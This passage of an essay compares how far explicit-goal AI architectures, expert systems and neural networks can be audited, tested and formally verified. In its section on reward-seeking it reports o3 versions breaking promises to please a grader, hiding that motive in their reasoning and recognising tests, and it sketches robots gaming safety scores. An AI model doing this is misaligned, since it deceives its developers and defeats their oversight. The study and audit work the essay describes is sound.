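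In all these experiments, the researchers planted the behaviour, usually with a short extra round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, so an objective that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find. The researchers also knew the right answer, so they could mark the investigator's ten guesses. An auditor of a real model would have to work out which of the ten, if any, was true.

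### A maze agent with one written goal

Learned systems can have explicit goals too. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) studies an agent that receives a single goal, such as a location in a maze, and no reward for getting closer to it. The goal is easy to read, but it doesn't explain how the agent explores the maze so effectively before first reaching the goal.

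The agent's network turns each state *s* into a list of numbers, $\psi(s)$, and does the same with the goal *g*. Bastankhah and colleagues proved, under an assumption about how well training works, that the agent acts as if it were collecting a reward of

$$\psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)$$

in every state, with later rewards counting for less. This quantity measures how similar the state looks to the goal according to what the network has learned so far. Suppose it is 0.8 for a dead end on the far side of the maze and 0.1 for the corridor next to the goal. The agent will head for the dead end. Each time it goes there and fails to find the goal, training lowers the dead end's score, until the corridor becomes more attractive. Once the agent does reach the goal, training raises the scores along the successful path, and the agent keeps using it.

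This is an implicit goal in the sense used earlier, and it differs from the written one. From the written goal alone, an engineer would expect the agent to prefer the corridor, but by also calculating the similarities, they could predict the detour. The experiments confirmed that the agent heads for places that look like the goal, even when they are far from it. Bastankhah and colleagues also used what they had learned to make the agent explore more safely. In a different maze-solving network, researchers could redirect the agent by changing a single activation, though in many mazes only to about half of the possible locations.

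The agent's exploration does not depend on a neural network, since the agent explored in the same way when Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the network with a simple table of learned representations. A cognitive architecture that learned its own measure of similarity to a goal could therefore develop the same hidden preference, even if anyone could read its goal atom. However, the researchers knew the training method and could derive the implicit reward mathematically. The tasks were mazes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks, and nobody has a comparable derivation for the goals of a large language model.

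### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Developers train many language models by having an automated grader score the models' answers. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so developers can't tell them apart by watching them in ordinary use.

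Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model followed its developers or its grader by changing what it believed about them. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty, and the second set swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The copy trained on the first set would break the promise more often than the other if the model followed its grader, and less often if it followed its developers.

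They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that had no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Both sets of documents mentioned honesty often, which probably made the models more honest overall, but this would not explain why the two copies differed.

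The pattern also appeared in matters of no moral importance, such as whether to write code with double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader when the grader's supposed preferences conflicted with those of users or of OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between two other parties, which makes it less likely that later versions had just become more responsive to documents of any kind. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests. This raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 percentage points to 86.

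Reading the model's written reasoning would be simpler, but that reasoning may not mention the grader even when the model's action suits it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7 in 100 transcripts had this omission. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would also be simpler, but some models recognised this as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

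This experiment partly counters Thórisson's claim that only explicit goals can be compared and deliberately changed. Højmark and colleagues compared two possible aims in a system where neither was written down, by changing a belief and measuring the effect. This took much more work than looking up a goal in NARS, because it required thousands of invented documents and new training for each copy. They also had to suspect reward-seeking before they could test for it. The result applies only to the situations they tested, since the same model might follow its grader in programming tasks and something else in conversation.

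### When an audit finds nothing

Audits of real models will often find no hidden goal, and the AuditBench success rates can be used to estimate roughly how much that result lowers the chance that a model has one. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 models have a harmful hidden behaviour, and that an auditor reports only behaviours that really exist. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%. At that rate, the auditor would catch about 2 of the 10 and pass the other 98 models, 8 of which would be harmful. A model that passed would therefore still have about an 8% chance of being harmful, down from 10%. With the best tool on the easiest group, where the success rate was 86.6%, that chance would be about 1.5%. An auditor of a new model doesn't know which group the model resembles.

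More effort would help, but inspecting a network's internals takes a lot of it. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their internal tools in several stages before the investigator could use it. AI agents now do much of this work, as when they described neurons for Tigges and colleagues, so people should need to spend fewer hours on it. The agents can still fail to draw the right conclusion from evidence they have seen, like the investigator that saw the programming features but didn't guess the cheating.

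With a complete list of goals in NARS, failing to find a harmful goal would be more informative, because a goal missing from the list could not be active at that moment. But neither the OpenNARS examples nor Rörbeck's study of AERA tested whether a person could find a harmful goal hidden among the others. Studies of learned systems have at least measured how often auditors fail.

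## Whether a readable label shows what the system will do

An auditor who searches a list of goals for a harmful one has to start with the labels, but a label is only a phrase that somebody typed, and it may not describe what the system does. If the kitchen robot's list includes "keep people safe", the auditor will probably move on to the next item, even though the robot may do very little to keep people safe.

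### McDermott's renaming test

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", names such as "GOAL" and "UNDERSTAND" that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of program will do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed that it understands without showing it, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it performs some part of understanding (reproduced in the blog post *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

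Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that the habit has survived and spread to the names of tests. When a program did well on a benchmark named after reading or question answering, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading, although the benchmark covered only a narrow version of the skill. Language models have since become much better at reading, but McDermott's point also applies to capable systems. Renaming a part keeps people from treating its old name as evidence of an ability, but doesn't show that the part lacks that ability.

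The table applies his test to an invented piece of the kitchen robot's memory, written in OpenCog's style.

| With labels | After renaming |
|---|---|
| Goal: "keep people safe" | G0034 |
| "Person near stairs" and "close stair gate" → "keep people safe", strength 0.9 | C12 and P7 → G0034, strength 0.9 |
| "Person on wet floor" and "sound alarm" → "keep people safe", strength 0.7 | C15 and P9 → G0034, strength 0.7 |
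| Drive program: "measure safety" | D3 |

The robot would behave as before, unless some part of it, such as a language model, read the labels as text. An auditor would have to work out what G0034 is from its links and the procedures that use it. The code for P7 pushes a gate until a latch clicks, and C12 becomes active when the camera detects an upright shape within a metre of the top step. So the robot shuts a gate when something shaped like a person comes near the stairs. None of these links concerns fire, knives or medicines, though the original label would have led most readers to expect that some did.

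D3 might be worse. If it counts the minutes since the microphone last picked up a cry, the robot could raise its score by closing the kitchen door, because the microphone would pick up fewer cries. The label "measure safety" doesn't show this, whereas an auditor who saw only "D3" would at least have a reason to open the program.

Links have labels too. Paine (2009), a summary of McDermott's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* under the same title, notes that McDermott spent three pages on the abuse of "is a". A link labeled "is a" from "toddler" to "person" is useful only if some procedure uses it to apply what a robot knows about people to toddlers. Without such a procedure, the robot might leave the gate open for a toddler, the person most likely to fall.

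### A medical program with readable rules

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections such as meningitis. It had explicit goals, such as identifying the organism causing the infection, and it worked backwards from them through if-then rules that a doctor could read in English. Its advice scored well in formal evaluations. We can therefore use it to test what readable names leave out in a program that worked.

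A user could type WHY whenever MYCIN asked a question. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). The user types WHY three times. The answers lead first to whether the patient's immune system is suppressed, then to whether the patient is taking steroids, and finally to which organisms might be causing the infection. The last step uses a rule for patients with bacterial meningitis and only circumstantial evidence. If such a patient is taking steroids, the rule suggests *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.4 and two other bacteria with lower values. The user can read the goal and trace the question back to it.

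William Clancey expected rules like these to make good teaching material, so he built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on them. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) includes a dialogue in which a student suggested that a 34-year-old patient might be infected with *Neisseria* and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON wrongly replied that the age was not evidence for this, although MYCIN had a rule linking ages 15 to 55 with *Neisseria*. MYCIN could not apply the rule because it had not yet settled the other conditions, and nothing in its memory recorded that age was the condition pointing to *Neisseria*.

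In another rule, a patient who is over 17 and an alcoholic may be infected with *Diplococcus*. The age condition only stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic; it has nothing to do with the disease. The two age conditions look alike, and a reader can tell their purposes apart only by already knowing something about medicine or children.

MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. It established that a patient had meningitis before considering whether the meningitis was bacterial, because its authors had written the conditions in that order. They were working from general diseases to specific ones, but MYCIN had no record of which diseases were more general. Clancey found that its memory did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Sometimes there was no strategy to explain. MYCIN asked whether a patient lived in crowded conditions before it asked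 about alcoholism because rule 533 came before rule 535, and the rule numbers depended on when the authors had entered the rules.

In rules about causes, the certainty values combined the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider the disease when choosing treatment. A reader who took the 0.4 for *E. coli* as a probability would therefore have misread it.

### Reasons that were never in the program

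MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 on why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN had only the rule, not the reason for it. A doctor who knows the reason can decide to break the rule when a child may die of an infection and no other drug is available.

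The people who wrote the rule had only some of the omitted reasons in mind. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they seemed to be working out a reason on the spot.

MYCIN's rules also show that a label can become misleading even in a system that does not learn. One of MYCIN's goals was to decide whether an organism was "significant", meaning that it deserved treatment. As people added rules, "significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and evidence that the sample was not contaminated, a change Clancey calls "concept broadening". This did not make MYCIN's advice worse, because an author who wanted to influence a conclusion only needed a rule that pushed it in the right direction, but it made the rules harder to understand and change. *The Epistemology of a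 Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that people who had not written the original rules found the rule set difficult to modify.

How much this counts against readable designs depends on the gap. Clancey recovered most of MYCIN's strategy by working out which rules called which others. He listed nine questions that the program settled in order, from whether there was an infection to which bacteria the treatment should cover. That strategy was in the program, although it took an expert to extract it. Nobody had included the reason for the tetracycline rule, so reading the program could not have revealed it.

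### What NEOMYCIN made explicit

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stored separately several kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules had mixed together. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, take the rule about alcoholism apart:

| Hidden in the MYCIN rule | Separate item in NEOMYCIN |
|---|---|
| The order of the conditions, from meningitis to bacterial meningitis | A tree of diseases, and a general strategy for searching it |
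| The age limit, which prevents a silly question about children | A "screening" rule about when to ask |
| The condition that there is only circumstantial evidence | A general rule for combining circumstantial and laboratory evidence |
| The connection between alcoholism and *Diplococcus* | A direct link between the finding and the disease |

MYCIN repeated the principle about circumstantial evidence in 40 pairs of rules, so an engineer who wanted to change it would have had to find and edit every pair.

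The strategy became a set of 30 tasks and 74 "metarules", which determine what to do next and contain no reference to medicine. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) shows how this changed the program's explanations. When NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient called Mary has been in hospital recently and the user types WHY, it replies that it is rounding out its information by looking generally into her medical history. When the question is about fever, it replies that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. The program also logs every task it starts and every metarule that succeeds, so a user can ask to see the steps it has taken on a task so far.

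Because the strategy contained no medical knowledge, the group could reuse it in HERACLES, a general tool for building diagnostic programs. But in trials of NEOMYCIN, users had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of the strategy.

Rebuilding MYCIN as NEOMYCIN took many hours of discussion with the people who had written MYCIN's rules. NEOMYCIN could not properly explain any step that ordinary program code still controlled, so Hasling and colleagues turned two more functions, one for acquiring data and one for applying rules, into tasks and metarules. They still had no explanation of why the metarules came in a particular order or what justified them. MYCIN had lacked the same kind of explanation for its rules.

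The group once went further and rewrote the interpreter, the program that runs the metarules, as a set of logical rules. This made more of the program explicit, but it also made NEOMYCIN about ten times slower, and Clancey reports that it left the procedure "too obscure to read or maintain". The group went back to the original interpreter.

In the 1970s, Clancey's group thought an explanation showed objectively why a rule was correct. By 1993, Clancey described such explanations as design rationales that people construct afterwards. They help people interpret and improve a rule, but they don't prove that it is correct.

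OpenCog, NARS and AERA could be easier to inspect than MYCIN in some ways and harder in others. AERA's causal models could in principle include the step from tetracycline to discoloured teeth, and NARS keeps some record of the evidence behind a belief, so these systems could give reasons that MYCIN lacked. But when a robot has learned a rule for itself, an engineer has no author to consult. Importance values and priorities also play the role that rule order played in MYCIN, but they change from moment to moment, whereas rule 533 always came before rule 535.

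### Readable goals with an opaque model of the world

Some AI safety researchers ask for much less than a readable MYCIN. They would keep readable goals separate from an opaque model of the world, so that one part of the system predicts outcomes and another rates them. If people could read the ratings and be sure that the system used no others, they would know what it was trying to achieve, even if they didn't know how it would do so. Some of these researchers hope to find such a division inside a trained neural network and replace the part that rates outcomes with one that people have written.

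In the standard form of this design, the system chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $s$ after that action and $U(s)$ is the rating of the outcome. $P$ is the opaque model of the world and $U$ is the readable goal. For a household robot, the engineers might write

$$U(s) = -(\text{number of injured people in } s)$$

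An outcome $s$, however, is a description produced by the robot's own model. To count injured people, $U$ must use the model's learned representation of injury. After McDermott's renaming, the goal becomes "minus G0034 of $s$". The formula is still as short and clear as before, but the only part that matters to the reader, what G0034 represents, is inside the opaque model.

Suppose the engineers test G0034 by showing the robot 1,000 scenes, and its count of injured people matches theirs in 990. That is good evidence about the current model, but the robot then spends a year in the house and keeps learning. Because bandages are easier to see than wounds, its representation of injury gradually comes to depend more on bandages. Nobody has edited the goal, but the robot can now raise its rating by removing a bandage. This is the representation drift described earlier, and it happens in the part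 of the system that the argument says engineers need not read.

Thórisson and Talevi (2024), in *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial*, give a reason to expect that a readable goal will not by itself show what a system will do. In their theory, what a piece of information means to an agent depends on the predictions the agent draws from it, and on the goals and plans that follow. The agent makes those predictions using models that it keeps revising. In one of their examples, an agent is driving a car and someone points out a pedestrian. The pedestrian matters to the agent's goals because its models of how people walk and how the car moves predict a collision. If the models failed to predict the collision, the same goal and the same pedestrian would produce no reaction.

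Engineers could instead define the goal by a sensor reading, such as a smoke detector reading below some level. This definition is readable, and learning doesn't change it. But it leaves out dangers that produce no smoke, and the robot might satisfy it by covering the detector. A definition in terms of learned concepts comes closer to what people want but is less stable.

Another proposal is to track the goal's concept as the model changes. If a system learned the chemistry of rubber and kept the links between its chemical and everyday descriptions, a program might still be able to locate "tyre" in the new description. The same method might find "injured person" after the robot had learned more about wounds. The method would require that people or their tools could follow the model from one level of description to another, so the parts of the model that the goal depends on would no longer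 be opaque.

A separate readable goal would still be useful. Engineers could check, for instance, that it contained no term for the manufacturer's profits and that the robot used it in every decision. But to know what the robot would do, they would also need to know its predictions. A robot with the same concept of injury as everyone else might still lock a child in a bedroom because it predicted, perhaps correctly, that children in locked bedrooms rarely get hurt.

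### Labels that people have tested

McDermott held his imaginary researcher guilty only "until proven innocent". A label is more reliable if somebody has checked it against the system's links, uses and sensors, and explicit goals make some of those checks easier. An auditor can list every link into G0034 and every procedure that reads it. In MYCIN, a search for all the rules that drew conclusions about "significance" would have shown that they were about two different things.

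Thórisson and Talevi propose a more exact standard, under which an agent's knowledge of a situation is grounded if an unbroken chain of causal models connects what it perceives to its top-level goals. The agent explicitly stores a reliability for each model, and the chain breaks if any of these falls below a minimum. In an invented example, a robot has a chain from a smoke sensor to the goal "keep people safe". Its model from sensor reading to smoke has a reliability of 0.98, its model from smoke to fire 0.90, and its model from fire to danger for people 0.60. If the minimum is 0.70, the chain breaks at the last model, and an engineer can see that the robot detects fires well but can't reliably connect them to danger for people. A running system implements the theory in rudimentary form.

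Reliability in this sense measures how well a model helps the agent predict, influence and explain events, not whether the agent's concept matches a person's. A robot might learn, very reliably, that people who stay in their chairs don't fall, and so treat sitting still as safety. The chain from its camera to its goal would be unbroken, but the robot would keep blocking the residents' way. Thórisson and Talevi also accept that some information, especially raw vision, won't be in readable symbols, so engineers would have to test that end of the chain from outside.

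A goal such as "battery charged" can pass all these checks. An engineer can compare the robot's value for it with a separate voltmeter, only a few procedures use it, and if someone replaced its label with G0034, the engineer could identify the goal again by watching its value rise at the dock. For a robot with two arms, "arms never in the same place at once" has a formal definition in terms of coordinates. Engineers can trust that label as far as the coordinates are accurate, provided that the system uses the definition itself and not a learned approximation. For a goal such as "people are safe", no instrument can supply the correct value, so engineers can only compare the robot's judgment with their own on cases they think of, and repeat the comparison as it learns. The label remains untested on all other cases. The robot's own assurance that it is keeping people safe would not help, since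 an agent can have false beliefs about itself.

By McDermott's standard, some labels in neural networks deserve more trust than an untested goal atom. Researchers wrote the neuron descriptions mentioned earlier after seeing what made each neuron fire, and then tested them. A programmer names a goal atom before seeing what it does, and the system runs the same whether or not anyone tests the name.

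## Whether behaviour can be checked before the system runs

Even if every label in a robot's memory is accurate, an auditor still has to work out what the robot might do, preferably before it runs. Learning and attention make this harder in NARS and OpenCog. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are a simpler test case because programmers write their goals and plans by hand, and the agents normally keep the plans they start with. If reading goals and plans is ever enough to predict behaviour, it should be enough for BDI agents.

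A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is actively pursuing). Each of its plans names the goal it serves, the conditions in which it applies, and the steps to take. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent that wants to get home:

| Plan | When it applies | Steps |
|---|---|---|
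| Train | A train is due | Walk to the station, check for delays, take the train, walk the rest |
| Bicycle | It is dry and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle |
| Bus | Always | Walk to the stop, check that buses are running, take the bus, walk the rest |

The agent chooses a plan that applies and starts on it. If a step fails, it tries another applicable plan that it hasn't tried yet. For example, if the trains are late and it is raining, the agent tries to take the bus. If the bus drivers are on strike but the rain has stopped, it may cycle. Anyone can read these plans in a minute.

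### Counting the paths

Winikoff and Cranefield counted the sequences of actions, or paths, that such an agent could follow. They arranged its goals and plans in a tree with $d$ layers of goals. Each goal has $j$ plans, any one of which can achieve it. Each plan has $k$ subgoals, all of which must be achieved, except for the plans at the bottom, which have none.

Let $G_d$ be the number of successful paths for a goal with $d$ layers, if the agent gives up as soon as anything fails. A goal in the bottom layer has $j$ plans, each of which can succeed in one way, so $G_1 = j$. A plan one layer up has $k$ subgoals that can each succeed in $j$ ways, so the plan can succeed in $j^k$ ways. The goal above has $j$ such plans to choose from, so $G_2 = j \cdot j^k = j^{k+1}$. In general $G_d = j\,(G_{d-1})^k$, so the exponent grows to $1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{d-1}$. For $k > 1$ this gives

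$$G_d = j^{(k^d - 1)/(k - 1)}$$

With $j = k = 2$ and $d = 3$, the whole tree has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. A successful run achieves one goal at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom, and chooses between two plans for each of the seven. The exponent is therefore 7, which gives $2^7 = 128$ successful paths, and a tester could try them all in an afternoon.

The number of paths is much larger if the agent can try another plan after a failure. For example, if a goal in the bottom layer has two plans, A and B, each consisting of one action, the agent can succeed with A, with B, with B after A fails, or with A after B fails. That makes four paths instead of two, and the extra paths multiply in each layer above.

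| Layers of goals ($j = k = 2$) | Successful paths, no second attempts | Successful paths, with second attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

Testing each of these 6.33 × 10¹² paths once would take about 200 years at a thousand tests a second. There are about 1.82 × 10¹³ more paths on which the agent eventually fails.

Programmers could forbid second attempts, but the agent would then be much less dependable. Winikoff and Cranefield also considered a tree with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three layers. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, the agent fails at its main goal 72% of the time without second attempts and 0.81% of the time with them. Many of the paths through this tree involve an implausible number of failures, but about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths have a failure rate of at most one action in ten, which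 is still too many to check.

Real agents don't have such regular trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a prototype that managed a business process at the carmaker Daimler. Its tree had 57 goals and 294,912 successful paths without second attempts. Allowing second attempts raised the number to between 9.66 × 10¹¹ and 2.98 × 10²⁰, depending on whether each plan at the bottom had one action or four. They worked from a published diagram and did not run the system, but its developers had reported trouble with testing. Changing one variable could activate many goals and cause the system to skip others. Some plans also switched goals off and on again, which the diagram of goals did not show.

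An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops can have at most 6,973,568,802 paths, while the agent with 62 actions has about 900 times as many. Most programs have far fewer paths than the maximum. Among all possible programs with seven statements, the maximum is 12 paths and the average is about 4. By this measure, the agent with readable goals is harder to test than ordinary software, mainly because it can recover from failure in so many ways.

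### A lower standard of testing

Testers of ordinary software rarely try to cover every path. A common minimum is branch coverage, meaning that the tests together follow each branch of the program at least once. Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents*, calculated that the agent with 62 actions would need 78 tests for branch coverage. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, raised that figure to 141 and roughly doubled the figures for three larger agents. The table uses the later numbers. Its last column gives the most tests an ordinary program of the same size would need if 1% of its statements handled errors, which is a realistic share.

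| Actions in the agent | Tests to cover every successful path | Tests for branch coverage | Branch coverage, ordinary program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 10,777 | 4,362 |

All of these test counts are feasible, and the agent with 776 actions needs fewer tests than the ordinary program. So the claim that BDI agents are impossible to test depends heavily on the testing standard used.

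The stricter standard has some merit, though, because an agent's earlier actions change the situation it faces later. Suppose the agent that wants to get home has left its bicycle outside the office. In one test, it successfully cycles home from the office. In another, it walks to the station, finds that the trains are late and successfully takes the bus. But if the buses aren't running either and the rain has stopped, the agent may try to cycle from the bus stop because it still has a bicycle, even though the bicycle is at the office. The tests covered the cycling plan and the failure of the train plan, but not this combination. An auditor might spot the mistake by reading the cycling plan carefully, since its condition doesn't mention where the bicycle is.

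### Proving that something never happens

An auditor may be able to rule out one kind of behaviour without checking each path separately. If none of the 42 plans in the smallest tree contains the action "break the door", then none of the 6.33 trillion paths contains it either, so the auditor only has to read the plans.

The bicycle problem is harder because it depends on the order of events. Researchers handle such cases with a model checker, a program that works through everything another program could do and determines whether a stated property always holds. Winikoff and Cranefield consider this approach promising because model checkers can group many cases together and engineers can combine results about separate subgoals.

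Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied model checking to agents for urban search and rescue, satellites and adaptive cruise control. They made the task manageable by changing what they tried to prove. Instead of the first property below, they check the second:

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{bad} \qquad\qquad \Box\,B_{\text{agent}}\,\neg\,\text{bad}$$

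Here $\Box$ means "at every future moment", $\neg$ means "not" and $B_{\text{agent}}$ means "the agent believes that". The first property is that nothing bad ever happens. The second is that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, so it never deliberately chooses something it considers unsafe. The model checker tries every combination of sensor information the agent could receive, so the engineers don't need an accurate model of the outside world.

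This is an advantage of written goals and beliefs, because the engineers can state the second property only if the agent has an identifiable item for each belief. But Dennis and colleagues stress that such a proof covers the agent's decisions, not their effects. If a robot's camera doesn't detect a toddler, the robot can knock the toddler over without believing that anything bad has happened.

The proof can apply to the program that the agent will actually run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly for this reason. The model checker AJPF can check agents written in the language GWENDOLEN before they run, so the check doesn't slow them down. It could check, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. Engineers could translate such properties into plain English so that people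 with no training in logic could confirm they were the right ones to prove. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that if engineers also write the agent's surroundings in Java, they can check both together. The result then covers what happens as well as what the agent believes, but only in the simulated surroundings.

The main obstacle to checking agent systems before they ran was their size. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield wrote that model checking worked only for quite small agent systems, and that one of the main earlier studies had left out recovery from failure. A longer version of Winikoff's *How Testable are BDI Agents* (2016) still described these methods as not ready for realistic programs.

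### Proof becomes cheaper

Proving security properties of software used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. That may no longer be the case. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

The proofs cover 239 places where testers normally try to crash the libraries by feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They hold for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible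 inputs of that size, so proof is possible even when the number of cases is huge.

The project also weakens the connection between proof and readability, because Claude proved these properties for compiled code, which processors run and people find very hard to read. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines, too long for a person to read, so people rely on a program to check them. The method needs a program with exactly defined behaviour and a precise statement of what to prove, but it doesn't need the program to have readable names.

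Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the kitchen robot illustrates it well. "The program never crashes" means much the same for every program, but a proof that "the robot keeps people safe" would be only as good as the robot's concept of safety. Engineers could prove that OpenCog's software never crashes and still not know which goal it would pursue.

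Making proofs easier to produce should help most with BDI agents, because engineers can state properties of the agents' explicit beliefs and plans. The 123 libraries are ordinary software, however, so the project doesn't show how well the method would work on an agent.

### Rules that change after the proof

The agents in these studies keep the plans that programmers gave them, whereas NARS, OpenCog and AERA learn new rules, so a proof about their current rules may not apply once those rules change. The method of Dennis and colleagues requires engineers to revise their model whenever they refine the agent, and they would then have to check it again. With a learning system, they might have to do this many times an hour. For NARS, the proof would also have to hold for every possible outcome of its random draws.

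Even limited rewriting makes analysis harder. In the agent languages 3APL and 2APL, programmers can write rules that turn a failed plan into a different plan. Winikoff and Cranefield say they cannot analyse such rules in general because the rules can be quite arbitrary. Plans that lead back to the same goal also remove the limit on the depth of the tree. In their example, a goal has two plans. One performs a single action, and the other performs an action and then sets the same goal again. With a limit of 62 actions, this tiny agent has about 3.8 × 10¹³ successful paths. A system that derives its own goals could easily create such a loop.

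If proofs come to need little enough computation, engineers could repeat them every night, but the robot might act on a rule it had learned that morning, before the next proof. They could make the robot wait for a new proof before using a new rule, but it would then learn more slowly. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes that the agent do some of the checking while it runs, using a model checker to examine the likely consequences of its choices. But it would use a model generated in advance, which would become outdated if the agent learned new rules.

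A proof would last longer if it concerned something that learning can't change. Suppose every command to the kitchen robot's arm has to pass through a small fixed program, which slows the arm down whenever a sensor detects something nearby. Engineers could prove that this program always works as intended, whatever the robot learns. But the proof wouldn't cover the robot's goals, and the same program could also slow an arm run by a neural network.

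### XCON's 6,200 rules

Readable rules can also become hard to manage when people write all of them. The Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system, XCON, to work out which components each customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

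An auditor who spent five minutes on each rule would need about 13 working weeks to read them all. If changes were spread evenly over the year, about 775 rules would have changed by then. Each rule might be as clear as it would have been in a small system, but the auditor would never have an up-to-date picture of the whole. Reading the rules one at a time would also not show how they affected each other.

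Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and starting to rewrite XCON in it. Like the rebuilding of MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, this was an attempt to reorganise rules that people could already read. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while its developers were still writing it, so their assessment covered only its potential to make maintenance easier.

XCON's results remained good while its rules became harder to edit, so it is better evidence about correcting a system than about predicting one. Auditors today would have an easier task, because an AI system could quickly read all 6,200 rules and look for conflicts.

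### The same standard for neural networks

Nobody can test a neural network exhaustively either. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 items each. That figure counts inputs, whereas the small BDI agent's 6.33 × 10¹² counts paths, so comparing them doesn't show that the agent is easier to test. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that a program that only squares a number has a single path, however many possible inputs it has. A simple neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so it could also count as having one path. One test would then cover every path but reveal almost nothing about the network.

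It is fairer to compare what engineers could prove about each system. They can state some properties of a neural network in terms of its inputs and outputs, such as "the steering angle never exceeds 30 degrees". To prove that the network never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, they would first have to find that belief among its weights and activations and define it exactly. The neuron descriptions that researchers have tested are accurate most of the time, but a proof needs a definition that holds in every case. A BDI agent already stores the belief as a definite item, though the belief may be false.

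Winikoff and Cranefield compare BDI agents with people. Examiners can certify a pilot or a surgeon but can't be sure that either will act correctly in every situation. Where a mistake could be disastrous, Winikoff and Cranefield recommend other precautions, such as a co-pilot or a second check of the information.

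## Whether people who read the internals catch and correct errors

A second check prevents a disaster only if the person doing it notices the mistake. The designers of cognitive architectures expect people to notice more mistakes when they can see how a system works. Researchers have tested this on much simpler systems, with mixed results.

### Pricing apartments with the model in view

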